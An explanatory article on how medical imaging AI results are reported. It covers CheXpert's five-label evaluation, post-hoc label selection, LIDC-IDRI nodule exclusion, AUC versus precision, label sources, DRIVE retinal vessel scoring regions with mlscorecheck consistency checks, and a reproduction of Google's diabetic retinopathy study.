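CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that labels each study for 14 observations by searching the radiologist's report. Twelve are abnormalities, and the other two are "support devices" and "no finding". They trained networks to predict all 14 but evaluated them on five, which they called the competition tasks: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. They say they chose these five for their clinical importance and their prevalence in the validation set.

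Prevalence is a good reason to score only some labels, because radiologists labelled only 200 CheXpert validation studies by looking at the images. Bajwa, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics*, used this validation set as their test set and counted 68 images with an enlarged heart but only 8 with pneumonia. For a true AUC of 0.80 on 234 images, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.035 for enlarged hearts and 0.095 for pneumonia. An average that included several findings as rare as pneumonia would depend heavily on a few patients.

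Clinical importance is harder to define. Pneumothorax can be fatal and is more common than consolidation in CheXpert's training data (9.2% of studies against 6.8%), but it is not among the five. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) compares four datasets on six "clinically significant" findings, of which only cardiomegaly and pleural effusion are also on Stanford's list. Bajwa's group scored four findings, including pneumonia despite the eight images.

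Irvin and colleagues also used the five competition findings to select networks, keeping the ten saved versions from each training run with the highest mean AUC on those findings. A version's ability to detect fractures, for example, did not affect selection. The paper gives no AUC for the other nine observations, so its results cannot be extended to them.

### How later papers used the five

The first papers to follow the protocol were mostly clear about it. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, trained on all 14 labels and state in the abstract that their AUC of 0.940 covers "5 selected pathologies" on the validation set. The Stanford group ran the evaluation on the hidden test set for them, and the mean AUC was 0.930.

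As later papers cited one another, they gave shorter explanations for using the five labels. *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) uses them because earlier literature suggested them. *Multi-task Paired Masking with Alignment Modeling for Medical Vision-Language Pre-training* (2023) calls them the official setting and the most representative findings, although Irvin's group never claimed that they represented the other nine. *Enhancing medical vision-language contrastive learning via inter-matching relation modelling* (2024) describes CheXpert as a dataset with five labels, and *GLINT* (2026) lists it as having five classes, so someone who reads only these last two papers would not learn that the dataset has nine more.

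Two papers that average scores over the same five findings may still have used different images. Because Stanford did not release the test set at first, many groups tested on the validation images instead. *Multi-task Paired Masking* used all 234, while *GLoRIA* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used 202. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) used the 500 test images.

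Huang's group created a second test, CheXpert 5x200, which has 200 images for each of five conditions. They needed it for zero-shot classification, in which a network compares an image with written descriptions of each condition and picks the closest match, without having trained on labels for the task. An image that shows two conditions has two right answers, so they kept images that were positive for only one. The reason is sound, but such images are unusual, since by Irvin's counts a study in CheXpert's training set has 2.3 positive labels on average, including support devices. Each condition also makes up a fifth of the test, although consolidation appears in only 7% of CheXpert's training studies and effusion in 40%.

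GLoRIA, the network Huang's group built, classified 61% of these images correctly, where guessing would give 20%. Tiu and colleagues ran the same network on the full test set, where an image can show several conditions or none, and its mean AUC for the five findings was 0.534, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and Tiu's group, which was promoting its own method, may not have found the best way to get yes-or-no answers from GLoRIA. Even so, the two results show that a good score on 5x200 is weak evidence that a network can determine whether a particular finding is present.

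The 5x200 subset is also hard to rebuild from the paper. The list of conditions reads "Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly, Edema, Pleural, Effsion", which splits pleural effusion in two and omits consolidation. Later papers include consolidation and add variants. *Enhancing medical vision-language contrastive learning* uses a MIMIC-5x200 subset built from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning* (2024) also tests on CheXpert 8x200, which adds pneumonia, pneumothorax, fracture and "no finding" but drops consolidation. Guessing gives 12.5% accuracy with eight classes and 20% with five, so accuracies on the two subsets are not comparable.

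Developers of recent vision-language models, which process images and text together, usually state which labels they scored, but the choice changes between releases. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) uses the five findings for CheXpert and two, lung opacity and pneumothorax, for ChestX-ray14. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses all 14 observations for CheXpert and adds fracture for ChestX-ray14. Including more findings is an improvement, but the CheXpert averages in the two reports measure different things.

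*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gives its model's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, as 60.6 for the five findings and 60 for all classes, so the choice of labels made almost no difference for this model. The team could compare it with Google's models only on the five findings, because Google had published no other scores, and the comparison contains mistakes. The text gives MedGemma's published average as 41.1 in one sentence and 48.1 in another. The averages printed for Med-Gemini and Gemini Ultra, 48.3 and 42.6, match the scores for the individual findings only if the two averages are swapped. Readers can spot this mismatch because the paper prints the score for every finding.

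### When the choice of findings decides which method wins

In at least two published comparisons, the winner depends on which findings are averaged. *ChEX* (2024) presents a network that writes radiology reports and compares its F1 score on each of the 14 observations with that of a larger system, MAIRA-1. ChEX has the higher average over CheXpert's subset of five observations (50.4 to 47.6), but MAIRA-1 has the higher average over all 14 (38.6 to 32.6), partly because ChEX scored zero for fractures and for pleural abnormalities other than effusion.

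The other comparison comes from Tiu's group, whose network CheXzero learns from X-rays and their reports without separate labels. They compared it with a version of CheXNet trained on labelled images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and list AUCs for eight labels. CheXzero has the higher mean AUC on the four that are among CheXpert's five labels (0.882 against 0.870), but CheXNet has the higher mean across all eight (0.842 against 0.811). Tiu's group openly state in their abstract that CheXzero did better on three of the eight.

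CheXzero's other results on PadChest suggest that the five findings are easier than most, at least for this network. Its mean AUC for the five was 0.897, but 19 of the 57 findings with more than 50 positive images had an AUC below 0.70. The mean of 0.889 that Tiu's group reported for the five on CheXpert should therefore not be taken as the network's accuracy on chest X-rays in general. Like Irvin's group, they had used the mean over the five to choose which versions of the network to keep.

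### The same network with three averages

ChestX-ray14 is useful for measuring the effect, because Gündel and colleagues published an AUC for every finding. Their network's results on the official split, from highest to lowest, were:

| Finding | AUC | Finding | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 0.896 | Fibrosis | 0.818 |
| Emphysema | 0.895 | Atelectasis | 0.767 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.883 | Pleural thickening | 0.761 |
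| Pneumothorax | 0.846 | Nodule | 0.758 |
| Oedema | 0.835 | Consolidation | 0.745 |
| Effusion | 0.828 | Pneumonia | 0.731 |
| Mass | 0.821 | Infiltration | 0.709 |

The 14 values add up to 11.293, so the mean is 11.293 / 14 = 0.807. The five findings that share a name with CheXpert's add up to 4.058, for a mean of 0.812. The five highest values add up to 4.355, for a mean of 0.871. The same calculation for the other two sets of results in the paper gives:

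| Network and test set | All 14 | CheXpert's five | The network's own best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, official split | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.824 |
| Gündel and colleagues, official split | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.871 |
| Gündel and colleagues, random patient-level split | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.911 |

Wang's older network scores lower than Gündel's on all 14 findings. But if Wang's group had reported only its best five findings and Gündel's group had reported all 14, the older network would have appeared better, scoring 0.824 against 0.807. Reporting only the best five raises Gündel's score on the official split by 0.064, almost twice as much as switching to the random split does.

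Choosing CheXpert's five findings raises the mean AUC much less. There are 2,002 ways to choose five findings from 14, and the mean of Gündel's official-split AUCs has a standard deviation of 0.022 across those choices. CheXpert's five average 0.005 above the mean for all 14, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the best five average almost three standard deviations above it. On the random split, CheXpert's five average 0.023 above the overall mean, or about one standard deviation.

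### Subsets fixed in advance and subsets chosen afterwards

If a group chooses a subset of labels before testing, the choice can make the task easier or harder, but it can't favour the group's method by selecting labels on which it scored well by chance. If the group picks five labels after seeing all 14 scores, it keeps those on which its network happened to do well, and even a reasonable-sounding explanation for the choice doesn't remove this bias.

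CheXpert's five labels were public by January 2019, so a later group that used them for CheXpert did not invent the list to suit its network. It could still have chosen between the five, all 14 and 5x200 after seeing the results. We can be less certain about Irvin's own paper, because the group that chose the five labels had also trained the first networks on all 14. There is no sign that the group looked at the test results first, and the small number of positive images is a sufficient reason for the choice, but we cannot rule it out from the paper alone.

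A dated analysis plan or a competition's published rules would be the best evidence that a group chose its subset of labels before seeing the results. Using the same subset for every dataset and every competing method also helps. A subset is more suspicious when it changes between a group's papers without explanation or closely matches the labels on which the group's network scores highest. If a paper provides scores for every finding or predictions for every image, readers can compute other averages themselves, so the group's intent matters less. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) reports F1 scores for both the five-label subset and all 14 labels.

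*Towards Predicting Temporal Changes in a Patient's Chest X-ray Images* (2024) generates an image of a patient's future X-ray and uses an existing classifier to check which findings it shows. The paper openly selects findings after seeing results, reporting only the four for which the classifier's AUC was above 0.75 on the study's test set. This filter is reasonable because a classifier that cannot recognise a finding cannot judge whether a generated image shows it. The filter also depends on the classifier's results, not those of the method under study. Choosing the findings on the validation images would have served the same purpose without using the test set.

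### Leaving out indeterminate lung nodules

Researchers can also make a test easier by removing cases instead of findings. LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans that is still in use, and *GLINT* includes it among its classification tests. Up to four radiologists marked the lung nodules (small round spots that may or may not be cancer) in each scan. They rated each larger nodule's likelihood of cancer from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious), with 3 meaning indeterminate. Many groups count nodules with an average rating below 3 as benign and those above 3 as malignant, and drop the rest.

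The dropped nodules are the ones that radiologists found hardest, and a network will probably find many of them hard too. Suppose that a share u of the malignant nodules and the same share of the benign ones are indeterminate. AUC compares pairs of one malignant and one benign nodule, so

AUC on all nodules = (1 − u)²·A(clear) + 2u(1 − u)·A(mixed) + u²·A(indeterminate),

where the three values of A are the AUCs for pairs with no, one or two indeterminate nodules. With invented but plausible values of u = 1/3, A(clear) = 0.95, A(mixed) = 0.75 and A(indeterminate) = 0.50, the result is 0.81. A paper that drops the indeterminate nodules would report 0.95 for the same network.

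The exclusion also makes papers hard to compare, because groups define "indeterminate" in different ways. If four radiologists rate a nodule 1, 3, 3 and 3, the mean is 2.5 and the median is 3, so a group that uses the mean counts the nodule as benign, while one that uses the median excludes it. A nodule rated 2, 3, 3 and 5 counts as malignant by the mean but is also excluded by the median. Some groups also require that at least three radiologists marked the nodule, which removes more of the doubtful ones. Two papers can use LIDC-IDRI with the same split by patient and still test on different nodules.

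There are serious reasons to exclude nodules rated 3. Most LIDC-IDRI nodules have no biopsy result, so the radiologists' ratings are the only available labels, and a rating of 3 does not indicate whether a nodule is benign or malignant. Labelling all of these nodules benign, or all malignant, would introduce errors and could penalise a network for correct predictions. Excluding them is reasonable if the paper claims only that its network agrees with radiologists about nodules on which they have a clear opinion. The resulting score does not support a claim about diagnosing cancer, since the remaining labels are also opinions. The exclusion also removes the patients for whom a doctor would most want a second opinion.

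CheXpert's labeling program marks a finding as uncertain when the report says something like "possible". For consolidation, there are 23,976 uncertain studies and 12,730 positive ones, so dropping the uncertain studies removes 65% of those with possible or definite consolidation. Irvin's group reports that most uncertain cases of cardiomegaly are borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". When they ignored uncertain labels in training, the AUC for cardiomegaly was 0.828, compared with 0.854 when they treated "uncertain" as a separate class.

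For the CheXpert validation and test images, radiologists rated each finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent. The first two ratings counted as positive and the last two as negative, and a majority vote then decided the label, so every image stayed in the test. The same method could work for a new set of nodules, although some labels would still be guesses. With the existing LIDC-IDRI ratings, a group can report one score for the clear nodules and another that includes the indeterminate ones under a stated rule. It needs to score the same network on both sets to measure how much the exclusion helped.

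### AUC and precision for rare findings

The choice of measure can hide a weakness as effectively as the choice of findings. Precision depends on how common a finding is:

precision = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)],

where p is the share of images with the finding, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, precision is 0.84 for effusion, which 40% of CheXpert's training studies show, but only 0.37 for consolidation, which 7% show. For a finding in 1% of images it is 0.07, so 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. AUC does not change with p, and so it can't reveal this.

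The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision over all thresholds. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to p, the proportion of positive cases, whereas it gives an AUC of 0.5. On CheXpert's test set, Irvin's network had an AUC of at least 0.9 for consolidation but an AUPRC of 0.44. For effusion, its AUC was 0.97 and its AUPRC was 0.91.

Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, trained DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 with five random splits. Oedema and effusion had similar AUCs, 0.91 and 0.89, but AUPRCs of 0.05 and 0.39. They also reviewed 68 papers on chest X-ray classifiers from 2019 and 2020, and AUC was the main measure in 57. Of the 54 papers in which fewer than a third of the test images belonged to the rarer class, 30 reported only measures that the more common class dominates.

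AUPRC rises with p, so a network will score higher at a hospital with more sick patients even if it is no better at telling sick from healthy. The 5x200 subset raises precision in a similar way. At its prevalence of 20%, the sensitivity and specificity above give a precision of 0.67 for consolidation instead of 0.37. AUC is better for comparing datasets with different prevalence, while AUPRC or precision is better for judging how many false alarms a hospital would get. Reporting both kinds of measure, along with the number of positive images, makes it harder to select the more flattering score.

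### Labels from reports and labels from images

All of these scores also depend on whose answer counts as correct. Programs that label studies by reading radiologists' reports make simple mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR study that one such program labelled as pneumonia, although the radiologist wrote that there was no consolidation to suggest pneumonia. Even a perfect program would miss anything that the radiologist saw but left out of the report.

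In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) tested this for enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 studies and found an enlarged heart in 1,080. The public labels were positive for only 14 of those, or 1.3%. Among the 1,066 missed cases, the report explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 and did not mention one in the other 1,011.

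The 1.3% is the share of enlarged hearts that were correctly labelled in the team's selected cohort, not in MIMIC-CXR as a whole. The team used only inpatients who had not been transferred to intensive care and excluded X-rays from portable machines. From 14,200 examinations that radiologists had relabelled, they selected those with an enlarged heart and matched them to others without one by age, sex and eight other characteristics. Half of the audited studies therefore show an enlarged heart.

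More importantly, 1,998 of the 2,160 studies (92.5%) carried the public label "no finding", and the paper doesn't explain why the share is so high. CheXpert's program assigns "no finding" only if it has marked no abnormality as positive or uncertain, so a study with that label cannot also be positive for an enlarged heart. This rule accounts for 979 of the 1,066 misses. In the remaining 162 studies, the radiologists found 101 enlarged hearts, and the labels marked 14 of them (14%). That is still poor, but it is about ten times the overall rate, and 101 cases from an unusual cohort are too few to establish the true rate.

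The audit shows that "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR can't be read as a normal heart. Because of the matching, though, the 49% of "no finding" studies with an enlarged heart is not a natural rate. If the 1,080 were all the enlarged hearts among the 14,200 examinations, the rate in that pool was about 8%. The radiologists could also see the reports, so their labels are not based on the image alone. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues did not compare networks trained or tested on the two sets of labels, so their study doesn't show how much the missing labels change a benchmark score.

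Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, did make that comparison for testing. Two radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague resolved their disagreements. The same two labelled the reports without seeing the images. Of the 165 images judged to show atelectasis, 123 (75%) had no positive label from the report. For consolidation, the mismatch went the other way, and 93 of the 148 positive reports (63%) had no positive label from the image.

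Reports have some advantages over images as a source of labels. The radiologist who wrote the report knew why the patient had come, which helps to decide whether a white patch is an infection or something else. Radiologists also agree less when they read the image alone. Fytas's group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. For atelectasis, the two radiologists had a kappa of only 0.15 on the images. On the reports, kappa was at least 0.80 for each of the four findings that the group analysed in detail. The group limited its main analysis to findings with at least 50 positive cases in either set of labels, a rule that does not depend on how well any network performs.

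The choice of labels changed which network ranked first. The best network for atelectasis by the report labels ranked ninth by the image labels, and the best for consolidation by the image labels ranked 13th by the report labels. Rankings for pleural effusion barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. For the vision-language models that the group had fine-tuned, the two sets of labels gave almost unrelated rankings on atelectasis, with a correlation of 0.21. These models had similar scores, so small differences could move them several places, and sampling error explains part of the changes in rank.

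Average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 with the image labels and 0.71 with the report labels. Some of this gap may come from exclusions like those in LIDC-IDRI. Fytas's group left uncertain labels out of the scoring, which removed 248 image labels and 80 report labels across 12 findings.

Labels taken from a radiology report also depend on which section is used. In 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR, Fytas and colleagues labelled the section that describes the image separately from the section that gives the radiologist's conclusion, and the average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31. CheXpert's program reads only the conclusion, so a group that applies it to the whole report gets different labels for the same patients.

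## Retinal vessel segmentation: checking published scores by arithmetic

Researchers can change the score of a program that marks structures in an image by choosing which pixels to count, much as they can change an average score by choosing which chest findings to include. This happened for years in retinal vessel segmentation, where a program marks the blood-vessel pixels in a photograph of the back of the eye. According to Grand Challenge's *DRIVE* page, doctors use the length, width, branching and twisting of these vessels to diagnose and monitor diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

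DRIVE (Digital Retinal Images for Vessel Extraction) is one of the most widely used benchmarks for retinal vessel segmentation. It has 40 photographs, officially split into 20 for training and 20 for testing, according to *DRIVE*, a documentation page from the Swiss research institute Idiap. Each test image has two sets of hand-drawn vessel markings. One is the reference, and the other shows how well a second person agrees with it.

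Everyone tests on the same 20 images, but papers differ in which pixels they score. A retinal photograph is a bright disc on a black rectangle. Some papers score only the disc, others score the whole rectangle, and most don't say which. Kovács and Fazekas (2021) report in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* that the disc covers only 69% of a DRIVE image. The other 31% contains no vessels, which a program can easily learn, so scores for the disc aren't comparable with scores for the whole rectangle.

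### How much the black border adds

If a program has an accuracy of A inside the disc and marks no vessels on the border, then

whole-image accuracy = 0.69·A + 0.31.

Kovács and Fazekas scored the second person's markings at an accuracy of 0.9473 inside the disc and 0.9636 on the whole image, as the formula predicts. The markings were the same in both cases, but the error rate fell from 5.3% to 3.6%.

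Counting the whole image also raises the accuracy of a program that marks nothing. In one DRIVE test image, vessels make up 13.1% of the disc and 8.9% of the whole image, so an empty answer has an accuracy of 0.869 inside the disc and 0.911 over the whole image. In *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five programs on 244 images from six other datasets. They calculated every score inside the valid part of the image, and did not use accuracy to choose between programs because an empty answer does so well. They left out DRIVE because one of the five programs had been trained on it.

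Sensitivity, here the share of vessel pixels that the program marks, is the same with or without the border because all the vessels are inside the disc. Including the border raises specificity, the share of background pixels that the program leaves unmarked. It also raises AUC, since the border supplies about a third of all background pixels. If the program ranks every border pixel below every vessel pixel, an AUC of 0.97 inside the disc becomes about 0.98 on the whole image.

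The Dice score does not change, because it ignores background that the program correctly left unmarked. But segmentations with similar Dice scores can still differ in ways that matter to a doctor. Yan and colleagues show two images on which the same program had Dice scores of 0.742 and 0.741. In the first, many of the errors were along the edges of vessels. In the second, the program missed more of the thin outer vessels and scored lower on a measure of how well it followed the vessels' centrelines (0.737 against 0.795).

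### Working out which pixels a paper scored

Many papers on DRIVE report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. These three numbers are often enough to tell which region the researchers scored, even if the paper doesn't mention it.

Let v be the share of scored pixels that belong to vessels. Out of N pixels, vN are vessel pixels, and the program gets sensitivity·vN of them right. It gets specificity·(1 − v)N of the background pixels right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

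accuracy = v·sensitivity + (1 − v)·specificity,

so accuracy is a weighted average of the other two scores. Solving for v gives

v = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

Suppose two papers report the same sensitivity and specificity but different accuracies:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 0.957 | 0.964 |
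| Implied vessel share | 0.023 / 0.18 = 12.8% | 0.016 / 0.18 = 8.9% |
| Region with about this share | Disc | Whole image |
| Accuracy inside the disc | 0.957 | (0.964 − 0.31) / 0.69 = 0.948 |

Paper B has the higher published accuracy, but its program is worse when both programs are scored inside the disc. Its specificity of 0.98 includes the border, so the specificity inside the disc is about 0.97.

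### Why rounding and averaging matter

The formula is exact, but published scores are rounded. If a paper reports a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.96, each score could be off by up to 0.005. The vessel share could then be anything from 5.6% to 16.7%, a range that includes the shares for both regions. With three decimal places, the uncertainty in this example shrinks to about 0.6 percentage points either way, and with four to about 0.06.

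Kovács and Fazekas therefore check whether each region could produce all the reported scores to within rounding, instead of looking for one exact value of v. The reference markings give the number of vessel and background pixels in each region. If no whole numbers of correctly classified vessel and background pixels, up to those totals, would give the reported scores, the scores cannot come from that region.

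An example in Kovács and Fazekas (2023), *mlscorecheck*, shows how strict this check can be. A test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and a program gets 81 and 850 of them right, for an accuracy of 931 / 1,100 = 0.8464. A reported accuracy of 0.8474 would instead require about 932.1 correct answers. No whole number fits, even allowing for rounding up or down, so that score fails the check.

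Most papers on DRIVE also average their scores over the 20 test images, and the formula does not hold exactly for averages. Suppose vessels make up 10% of one image and 16% of another, and a program has a specificity of 0.98 on both but a sensitivity of 0.70 on the first and 0.90 on the second. Its accuracies are 0.9520 and 0.9672, with a mean of 0.9596. Putting the three averages into the formula gives a vessel share of 11.3%, although the true average is 13%. This happens because the program's sensitivity is higher on the image with more vessels.

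For averages, the test checks whether any combination of results on the individual images would produce the published numbers. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) calculate that even five small test sets with about ten positive and ten negative cases each allow roughly 10 billion combinations. They instead use linear integer programming, a standard method for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions. As a result, the test for averaged scores works only with accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy.

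Some researchers add up the pixel counts from all the images and then calculate each score once. The results usually differ only slightly from an average over images, but the test is sensitive enough for the difference to matter. If a paper doesn't explain how it combined the images, Fazekas and Kovács recommend testing both possibilities and rejecting the scores only if they fit neither.

### What 100 papers on DRIVE had scored

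Kovács and Fazekas applied these tests to 100 papers. The scores in 36 papers were consistent with evaluation on the disc, those in 28 with evaluation on the whole image, and those in the remaining 36 with neither. Only 29 papers stated which region they had used, and the scores agreed with that statement in only 15 of them.

In 91 of the 100 papers, the comparison with earlier methods mixed scores from different regions. After Kovács and Fazekas had converted the whole-image scores to the disc, the new ranking of methods had a correlation of only 0.18 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A position in the old ranking was therefore almost no guide to how good a method was. (Fazekas and Kovács later summarised the study more loosely, writing that about 30% of the scores fitted neither region and that the rankings in all 100 papers were unreliable.)

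The best accuracy after correction was 0.9582, which corresponds to about 0.971 on the whole image. A new method with a whole-image accuracy of 0.965 would seem to beat the record of 0.9582 but would actually be well behind it.

Comparing scores measured over different regions can also make programs appear to outperform people. *Retinal vessel segmentation by probing adaptive to lighting variations* (2020) compares seven automatic methods on DRIVE and ranks three of them above the second person's markings. Two of the three, by Zhu and by Zhao, have published accuracies of 0.9607 and 0.954. Both are higher than the second person's accuracy if it is measured inside the disc (0.9473), but lower if it is measured on the whole image (0.9636).

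Kovács and Fazekas found that neither region fits these two methods' scores. The simple formula gives vessel shares of 9.6% for Zhu and 11.7% for Zhao, both between the shares for the whole image and the disc. These figures alone would not rule out either region, because the scores are averages, for which the formula is only approximate.

Scores that fit neither region could result from a typing error, a disc outline the researchers made themselves or a different selection of test images, so they are not evidence of fraud. But readers cannot tell which of these happened, and therefore cannot convert the scores or rank the methods fairly.

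DRIVE supplies an official outline of the disc for every image, so the confusion did not arise from the lack of one. *DR HAGIS*, a later dataset from the University of Manchester, also supplies outlines, and comes with a statement that they are for measuring accuracy inside the disc only. An explicit rule like this would have made most of the detective work on DRIVE unnecessary, if researchers had followed it.

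### mlscorecheck and its use outside vessel segmentation

Kovács and Fazekas turned their method into a free software package, mlscorecheck. The user enters the published scores, the number of decimal places and a description of the experiment, and the package checks whether the scores are compatible with that experiment. The version described in 2023 has 17 general tests, including some for tasks with more than two classes and one for predicting numerical values. It also has more than 20 ready-made tests for ten medical datasets, seven of them retinal, so a user checking a paper on DRIVE does not have to count pixels.

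Users should read the package's output with some care, because the explanations of several examples in its documentation are wrong. One example on mlscorecheck's *Retina image processing* page has an accuracy of 0.9494, a sensitivity of 0.7450 and a specificity of 0.9793. The printed output shows no conflict with scoring within the disc, but according to the sentence below it, no reasonable method could have produced these scores. The formula gives a vessel share of 12.8%, which supports the output. The explanations of three other examples on the page also contradict the results above them.

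Fazekas and Kovács applied the method to research on predicting premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. A public dataset for this task has 38 recordings from premature births and 262 from others. Several teams had reported almost perfect predictions. An earlier team, which included Kovács, reimplemented the methods of 11 papers and traced the results to leakage. Before splitting the data, researchers had apparently balanced the two classes by generating artificial recordings that closely resembled the real premature ones.

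The arithmetic leads to the same conclusion with far less work. One of the papers reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. With these scores, the simple formula gives a premature share of 0.0286 / 0.0594 = 48.1%, but the share among the real recordings is only 38 / 300 = 12.7%. The paper mentions adding artificial recordings to bring the number of premature ones to 244, and 244 / 506 is 48.2%, so the artificial recordings must have been in the test data as well.

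Because the formula is only approximate for averages, Fazekas and Kovács also ran the full test. There are 918 ways to distribute the 38 and 262 recordings over five folds, and none is compatible with the published scores. With 244 premature recordings, they soon found a compatible distribution. It oddly puts a single premature recording in one fold and 100 in another, but it shows that the scores are possible.

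Fazekas and Kovács also selected ten highly cited papers to test on classifying photographs of skin lesions. Three were unsuitable for testing, and two showed no inconsistency. In another three, only a few sets of scores failed, perhaps because of typing errors. The last two had more serious problems. One reported accuracies higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Fazekas and Kovács tried several explanations, including swapped columns, but none made the numbers fit.

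The other paper had used unusual definitions. It calculated each score twice, treating first one class and then the other as the disease, and averaged the two results, weighted by class size. Sensitivity calculated this way equals accuracy. The scores are consistent under these definitions, but they can't be compared with ordinary sensitivities, and other papers had copied such figures into their rankings.

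### Consistent scores that are still wrong

Kovács and Fazekas call the evidence from a failed test indisputable, but it proves only that the published scores are inconsistent with the assumed experiment. The scores may be wrong, or the person running the test may have assumed the wrong number of cases, region or averaging method, as the second skin-lesion paper shows.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. mlscorecheck's *Introduction* warns that a pass cannot guarantee that the researchers followed the assumed procedure. Most forms of leakage, including the patient overlap in the Alzheimer's studies, leave the number of test cases unchanged, so the scores remain consistent. The arithmetic exposed the leak in the premature birth research only because the artificial recordings had enlarged the test set. Kovács and Fazekas report that some passing scores on DRIVE came from methods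 tuned on the test images.

The test also has little power when a paper gives few decimal places or when sensitivity and specificity are nearly equal. If both are 0.95, accuracy is 0.95 whatever the share of vessel pixels, so the three scores contain no information about the region evaluated.

The test also requires the numbers of positive and negative test cases, or a small enough set of possibilities to try them all, so it suits public datasets with an official split and is much less useful for private data. It cannot check most published results on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert because they are reported as AUC, which involves no single threshold and is not among the 20 scores that Fazekas and Kovács cover.

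## Google's eye and breast cancer studies: reproduction without the original code and data

Checking scores by arithmetic requires neither code nor images, but it cannot verify an AUC measured on private data. Testing such a result requires rebuilding the system from its published description and training it on other images. If the rebuilt system does worse, the different images are one possible reason. Google's best-known study of eye disease led to a reproduction of this kind, while its breast cancer study led to an argument about whether outsiders could even attempt one.

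### The 0.99 for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and many people with diabetes have their eyes photographed every year to catch it early. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a system to identify photographs of patients who should be referred to a specialist. They counted an image as "referable" if it showed moderate or worse retinopathy, signs of macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), or both.

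The team collected 128,175 images from EyePACS, an American screening network, and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each image three to seven times. The finished system averaged the outputs of ten neural networks.

They tested it on 9,963 newer EyePACS images (EyePACS-1) and on Messidor-2, a public benchmark with 1,748 images of 874 people from three French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded every test image, and the majority decided the label. The AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2.

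Both figures cover only images clear enough to grade. In EyePACS-1, 1,158 of 9,946 images (12%) were not. When the team included these images and counted them as referable, the AUC was 0.974. The team also chose the test graders for their consistency in earlier grading, and acknowledged that the system still needed to be tested against experts not involved in its development.

### A reimplementation with public images

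Google did not release its code, so Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) wrote their own to reproduce the algorithm using public data. They used the same type of network, image size and averaging over ten networks as Google. They trained on EyePACS images that Kaggle had released for a competition, held out 8,790 of these for testing, and also tested on Messidor-2.

| | Gulshan and colleagues | Voets and colleagues |
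|---|---|---|
| AUC, EyePACS images (different test sets) | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| AUC, Messidor-2 | 0.990 | 0.853 |
| Sensitivity, Messidor-2 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| Specificity, Messidor-2 | 93.9% | 71.2% |

The last two rows use the threshold that each team set for high sensitivity. At these thresholds, the rebuilt system missed 18 of every 100 referable images in Messidor-2, compared with 4 for Google's, and wrongly flagged 29 of every 100 non-referable images, compared with 6. The 95% confidence intervals for the rebuilt system's AUCs are 0.947 to 0.956 and 0.835 to 0.871, so chance variation in the test sample cannot explain the gap.

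Reproduction was difficult partly because Gulshan and colleagues had not published most of their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of images changes the network. They reported training with stochastic gradient descent, but members of the team later published a list of settings that included a different method, RMSProp. Voets and colleagues retrained everything with the listed settings and report that their results improved considerably.

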